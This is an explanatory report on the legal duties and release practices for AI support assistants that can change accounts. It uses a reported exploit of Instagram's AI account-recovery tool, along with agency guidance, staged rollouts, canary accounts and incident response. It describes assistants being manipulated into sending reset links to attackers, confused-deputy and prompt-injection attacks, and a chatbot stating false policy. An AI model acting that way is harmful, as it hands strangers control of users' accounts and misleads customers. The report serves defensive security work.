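Under Article 32 of the GDPR, companies must consider the state of the art, the cost of protection and the likely harm, but their security does not have to be perfect. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. However, the court also ruled that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was adequate. A company with dated test results and a signed release decision is much better placed to do that.

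Article 35 requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of biometric data to identify people, so a big platform that matches selfies to accounts will normally need one. It also covers extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects, which could include account bans. If a high risk remains after the company's precautions, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data, so a manager can't simply accept the risk on users' behalf. Breaches of these articles can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

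The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

The delay makes little difference to most account recovery. Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as an ordinary selfie check. It also doesn't list customer support or content moderation. But it does list emotion recognition, so a voice assistant that judged distress from a caller's tone could count as high-risk. If that assistant were on the market by December 2027, the rules would apply only after a significant change to its design, which gives companies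 a reason to launch early.

That delay did not cover the duty to tell users they are dealing with AI. The duty has little effect on security, since a thief gains nothing from thinking the assistant is human.

Under the amended law, the European Commission's AI Office supervises AI built into the largest platforms. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the office can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The office starts its examination with the risk assessments and audits these platforms already produce under the Digital Services Act. A platform that leaves its recovery assistant out of those documents may therefore have to explain the omission.

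US federal law has no general data security standard for consumer platforms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings cases one at a time, and its settlements bind only the companies that sign them, though other companies treat them as a guide. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Failing to run a cheap, obvious test is therefore more damaging to a company than missing a fault that only months of expert work could have revealed.

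In December 2023, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition on shoppers without testing its accuracy. The system had wrongly matched thousands of people to suspected shoplifters, and Rite Aid agreed not to use such technology for five years. The FTC also accused the web hosting company GoDaddy of advertising strong security while lacking basic protections. Under a settlement completed in May 2025, GoDaddy must have an outside assessor review its security programme every two years. A company that advertises rigorous testing should therefore keep records that support the claim.

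Meta has a more specific duty under its 2019 settlement, which covers Instagram and requires the company to conduct and document a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch. Meta does not appear to have said what its review of the HTS tool found.

### Official advice on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, while the faulty path at Instagram was open, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), creates no legal duties.

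The agencies' main recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, this rules out an assistant that changes contact details or removes 2FA on its own. Sending a link to the stored address might still qualify as low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in August, after an incident involving an AI agent.

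Other parts of the guidance concern the release decision directly. The agencies recommend that organisations:

- classify actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility
- require human approval for high-impact actions, with the designers and not the agent deciding which actions these are
- state in their policies who owns each risk and who is legally accountable
- have outsiders regularly review systems with extensive privileges

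They also describe an imagined support agent that can reach account functions. The agent keeps relying on permissions checked when it started, so an attacker who has compromised a scheduling tool can obtain data and manipulate refunds. The remedy is to check permission on every request. That would not have been enough at Instagram if, as Meta says, the check itself was broken.

The agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly reflect real use. This makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, so they advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Their advice supports giving more weight to what the assistant can do than to its test scores.

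NIST has published less that a company can apply immediately. In February 2026 it launched a programme on agent standards and, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, promised guidance in the following months. The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026).

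Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the proposal drew more than 600 responses and led to ten design principles on 27 October. The principles require each agent to have its own identity and minimal, temporary access, and they separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and recommends deterministic access decisions as part of the defence against confused deputies. A fixed check makes this kind of decision. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and the detailed practice guide has not been published yet.

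NIST's *Back to the Future*, an earlier post from the same project, also warns about fatigue among people who approve an agent's requests. A release plan that relies on human approval should therefore state how many requests each reviewer will handle.

NIST is also preparing security controls for specific uses of AI, including assistants and single agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* uses the term "super intelligence" because a September 2026 order told federal agencies to call AI that. It lists only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so a company cannot yet certify a support assistant against these controls.

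On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include a structured risk assessment before deployment, independent external auditors, and deploying only once leadership is satisfied. But the practices mainly concern agents that depart from their instructions on their own. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection, and probably excludes the Instagram resets too, so a company could follow the practices closely and still have a recovery tool that strangers can exploit.

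Voluntary guidance can still matter in a legal dispute. A regulator deciding whether security was reasonable, or matched the state of the art, may ask why a company ignored advice that six national agencies had published.

### Liability for what an assistant says and does

The best-known ruling on a support chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The policy on another page of the airline's website did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

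Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

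The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was small. The customer in that case relied on a false statement, whereas the owner of a stolen account has usually never spoken to the assistant, so a claim would need another basis, such as negligence, breach of contract or data protection law.

In the later US case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when employers used it. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in rejecting applicants. She saw no good reason for discrimination law to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people. She did not decide whether Workday was liable. The ruling suggests that a company supplying an assistant may share responsibility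 with the platform that uses it, so their contract should specify who tests what and who pays for failures.

No published ruling appears to have decided who is liable when an assistant gives a stranger control of an account. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

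The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they were not negligent. The damage it covers includes the destruction or corruption of private data, so someone whose family photographs disappeared after an account takeover might have a claim. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the income a small business loses while a thief controls its account.

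## Releasing in stages, monitoring and shutting down

Some faults appear only once real account owners and thieves use a system, however carefully the company tested it. A staged release limits how many accounts such a fault can affect, and monitoring helps the company find it sooner. Neither helps much unless the company can also switch off the faulty action quickly.

### From old cases to wider powers

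In a staged release, the company gives the assistant more powers or more users in steps, and takes the next step only if the results so far are good enough. The table gives an example for an account recovery assistant, with invented limits.

| Stage | Result that permits the next stage | Result that reverses the step |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 5,000 old cases, with no effect on any account | The assistant would have granted nothing in the known frauds | A change to the model, prompt or tools, which requires a new replay |
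| Suggestions that only support staff see | Staff who decide first agree with at least 97% of them | Agreement below 95%, or a suggestion to help a planted impostor |
| Low-harm actions on staff and test accounts, such as sending a link to the address on file | 30 days with no link to any other address | One link to another address |
| The same actions for 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all | 30 days at each size with no such link and no rise in complaints | One such link, or twice the usual complaints |
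| Wider powers, such as adding an address after an identity check, again starting with 1% | 60 days with fewer than 3% of owners refused and no theft through a failed check | One such theft, or more than 5% of owners refused |

Replaying old cases tests the assistant's decisions better than its conversation. If the assistant asks a question that the employee in the old case never asked, the record contains no answer. The records may also be wrong, because a theft that nobody noticed looks like a successful recovery.

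In the second stage, employees should decide before they see the suggestion, to avoid automation bias.

The percentages in the fourth and fifth stages must refer to the accounts the assistant can act on, because limiting who can talk to it is not enough. Meta had opened its assistant to locked-out users only in "select cases" in two countries, yet the breach probably reached accounts well beyond that group. If the account system had refused the assistant's requests for all but a random 1% of accounts, and the thieves had tried the same targets, about 202 accounts would have been affected instead of 20,225.

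A month without incidents may only mean that thieves haven't found the tool yet, or that they are saving a method until it works on more accounts. The company's own testers should therefore keep attacking the assistant throughout each stage. When a fixed check fails, software should automatically return the release to the previous stage, because the thefts could be over before staff finish discussing the failure.

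### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah has tied a staged release to patient numbers and results. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which its app issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm summary, describes the stages in Nolla's agreement with the state.

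| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians check every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to about the 500th | The app sends prescriptions itself, and physicians check all of them afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Physicians check a sample of at least 10% |

Accounts of the details differ. HealthDay reports 400 patients in the second stage, with weekly reviews followed by monthly samples. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports 500 patients, with daily reviews followed by weekly samples. A wrong prescription can go unnoticed for longer when reviews are less frequent.

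After the 100th patient, the review loosens only if Nolla has the state's approval, at least 95% agreement between the app and the physicians, and no missed "hard stops". A hard stop is a case the app must pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug.

A hundred cases is a small sample for this purpose. If physicians would agree with the app 92% of the time in the long run, it would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. At 96%, close to what Nolla says it achieved before the pilot, it would have about a 21% chance of falling short. The app's miss rate on hard stops is even more difficult to measure. If ten of the first 100 patients had a hard stop and the app caught them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 26%.

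In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, which resembles the replay stage. Nolla must report patient harm within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

An older Utah pilot shows that stages can slow a release. Doctronic's AI has handled prescription renewals since January 2026. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. After five months, physicians were still reviewing every case. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information on the other 9% (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing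 pilot*). The state began an independent review because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Holland & Knight list conditions for moving Nolla forward but none for moving it back. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side end the Doctronic pilot at any time for any reason. Utah took a milder step when its medical licensing board protested about that pilot, removing two drugs from the list and keeping the rest running.

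Account recovery can copy the combination of a short list of actions, a performance limit and outside approval, but not the move from checking in advance to checking afterwards. The most likely side effects of an acne cream are redness and dryness, and a patient can stop using it. A thief can sell a username minutes after receiving a reset link, so a review the following week would be too late to prevent the loss. Most acne patients also have no reason to deceive the app, so the first 100 are a fair guide to the next 400, whereas thieves change their behaviour when they learn that nobody is checking in advance.

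Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after it has been accepted and the change doesn't get the scrutiny the tool first received. Any new action added to a recovery assistant should therefore go through all the release stages.

### Signals of misuse

| Signal | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
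|---|---|---|
| A reset link goes to an address that was not on file | None | Which path sent it |
| A password change soon after a contact change | The owner is securing the account after a scare | Whether an existing contact or device approved the change |
| A burst of requests for short or famous usernames | A login failure has locked out many people at once | Whether ordinary usernames show the same rise |
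| Owners report resets they did not request | Somebody mistyped their own username | Whether the attempts continue, and where the links went |
| Somebody sells a recovery method in a public channel | The seller is lying | Whether the method works on a test account |

All but the first of these signals are weak on their own. A platform that froze every account whose password changed soon after its email address would mostly lock out rightful owners. Combinations of signals, such as a contact change, a new password and a new username within ten minutes, are more informative.

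Some misuse is visible only in patterns across accounts. The Instagram attackers used virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another location, to appear near their targets, so each request could look like it came from the owner at home. Counting how many unrelated accounts one device or network tries to recover in a day might have exposed the attack, though attackers can spread their requests over many networks.

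Account owners sometimes notice an attack before the company does. Shrivastava reports in *Meta fixes Instagram AI support flaw that let hackers take over accounts* that Jane Wong saw several attempts to reset her password before she lost her account. A "this wasn't me" button on every reset message would let the company track how many owners report resets they didn't request. Victims of the breach told 404 Media that they could not reach a human, so the lack of human support also deprived Meta of warnings.

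If the reports relayed by Engadget are right, Telegram users were discussing the weakness as early as March. A company can check a claimed weakness like this in a few minutes with one test account, so checking is practical even if many claims turn out to be false.

### The count that should be zero

The 20,225 accounts in Meta's filing with the Maine Attorney General average about 450 a day over the 45 days of the breach.

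An average of 450 links a day is easy to miss in a chart of all reset links. If Instagram normally sent 500,000 a day, for example, and the total varied by 5% from one day to the next, that would be a change of 25,000. But the number of links sent to unregistered addresses should be zero, so even one should trigger an alarm.

The true daily pattern is unpublished. The table spreads the 20,225 accounts over the 45 days in three invented ways.

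| Pattern | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| The same number every day | 449 | 449 |
| Doubling every week | About 25 | About 1,930 |
| 90% in the last three days | About 48 | About 6,070 |

The count would have been above zero on the first day in all three cases. If Meta had checked it that evening and switched the tool off, between 25 and 449 accounts would have been affected. The count would probably have been higher, because the wider total of 34,000 accounts that Isaac and Tan reported comes to roughly 756 a day.

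The program that produces this count should compare the log of sent messages with a separate copy of the account records. If it reused the recovery tool's own comparison of addresses, a bug in that comparison could make it report zero while links went to strangers.

That copy needs to predate any address the attackers added. If they added their own address to the account before the reset, as Shrivastava and others reported, a program that looked up the address afterwards would have found it on file. The count should therefore include "just added" addresses, as defined for the password reset grid.

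A zero can also mean that the program has stopped working. Engineers can test for this by putting one artificial violation into the log each day and confirming that the alarm goes off.

### Accounts that nobody should recover

A platform can also plant accounts that have no real owner. Nobody is entitled to recover them, so any successful recovery is either a system fault or a theft.

The company's own program uses some of these accounts to test the assistant, asking it every hour to send a reset link to the wrong address. This finds a fault even if no thief has discovered it, provided the accounts can reach every experimental version of the tool. Other accounts are bait, with believable photographs, some followers and short usernames that thieves would want, and the company waits for someone to steal them.

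Bait works quickly only when thieves take many usernames. In the Instagram breach they took more than 3,500, or about 78 a day on average. If they had chosen at random from 10,000 attractive names, 50 of which were bait, the chance of at least one alarm would have been about 32% on an average day and 93% within a week. The hourly test would have been faster and cheaper, but bait can reveal attacks that the test's programmers didn't think of.

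The alarm should go off when a reset link reaches a new address or a setting changes, not for every reset request, because people who mistype their own username will sometimes request a reset for a planted account. Few employees should know which accounts are planted, since a bribed support worker could otherwise avoid them.

### Switching off one action

Each action needs its own off switch, placed in the account system so that it applies to every entry point. The company can then stop resets while the assistant continues to explain rules, take reports and freeze stolen accounts, which victims need most during an attack.

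Meta paused the recovery experiment and left its other AI support running. A partial pause like this is reasonable if the company knows which path is faulty. If it doesn't, it should stop every action that can change who controls an account until it has tried the attack through each entry point. If someone claims the attack still works after the fix, the company should try it again.

The next steps overlap, and different people should handle them at the same time.

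**Links and sessions.** Cancelling unused links, as Meta did, stops thieves who have not yet used them. A thief who has already used a link is logged in, so the company must also end open sessions on the affected accounts and any accounts connected to them. It should undo changes to contact details and block username transfers.

**Returning accounts.** A locked account should go back to its owner through the contact details on file before the intrusion, and the identity check must not rely on anything the intruder could have read inside the account. Accounts that lost their usernames should come first.

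**Logs.** The company should copy the records before it repairs the code or automatic deletion removes them. It needs the conversations, the tool calls, the account records from before and after each change, and the versions of the model, prompt and code. If it deleted chat logs after 30 days, by 31 May it would have lost those from the first 15 days of the 45-day Instagram breach. The copies contain private data, so few employees should have access to them.

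**Notices.** Under the GDPR, a company must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Maine allows 30 days to notify residents, and Meta's date of 19 June meets that deadline. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta promised to notify "potentially impacted" users, which it defines to exclude anyone with 2FA. But a stranger may have reset the passwords of users with 2FA too, and those users would want to know that someone had targeted them.

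### Outside reports and the Okta breach

Outsiders often see an attack before the company does. Their reports need to bypass the support queue and reach someone who can test the method the same day and use the shutdown switch. Meta did not say in its letter whether anyone had reported the Instagram flaw before 31 May.

Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, published a detailed timeline after a breach of its support system in 2023. An intruder used a stolen service account to open files that customers had sent to the support desk. Some files contained session tokens, which let anyone who has them continue a logged-in session without a password.

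1. The intrusion began on 28 September. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity the next day, and the security company BeyondTrust did so on 2 October.
2. Okta investigated but found no suspicious downloads in its logs for 14 days. It had looked for files opened from within a support case. The intruder had opened them from a separate tab, which the system logged as a different kind of event.
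3. On 13 October, BeyondTrust supplied an internet address that the intruder had used. Searching for that address led Okta to the missing records.
4. On 17 October, Okta disabled the service account and cancelled the session tokens in the files.
5. In early November, Okta said that the intruder had obtained files from 134 customers and hijacked sessions at five. At the end of the month, it added that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system.

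Okta took 18 days from the first outside report to disable the stolen account. Meta disabled its tool on the day it says it discovered the flaw, but by its own account attackers had already been using the flaw for more than six weeks. Meta has not published a timeline comparable to Okta's, which includes the company's mistakes. Other companies can learn from these mistakes by asking whoever reports an attack for times and IP addresses, and searching all their logs for them, not only the places where they expect an intruder to go.

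Okta's second announcement is also a reason to treat early counts as provisional. A company that gives a total in the first week should say which logs it has and hasn't searched.

Before engineers restore a suspended action to an assistant, they should add the attack to the permanent tests and confirm that the old code fails the new test. They should then restart the release on test accounts, because thieves know the old method and will look for anything the repair missed.
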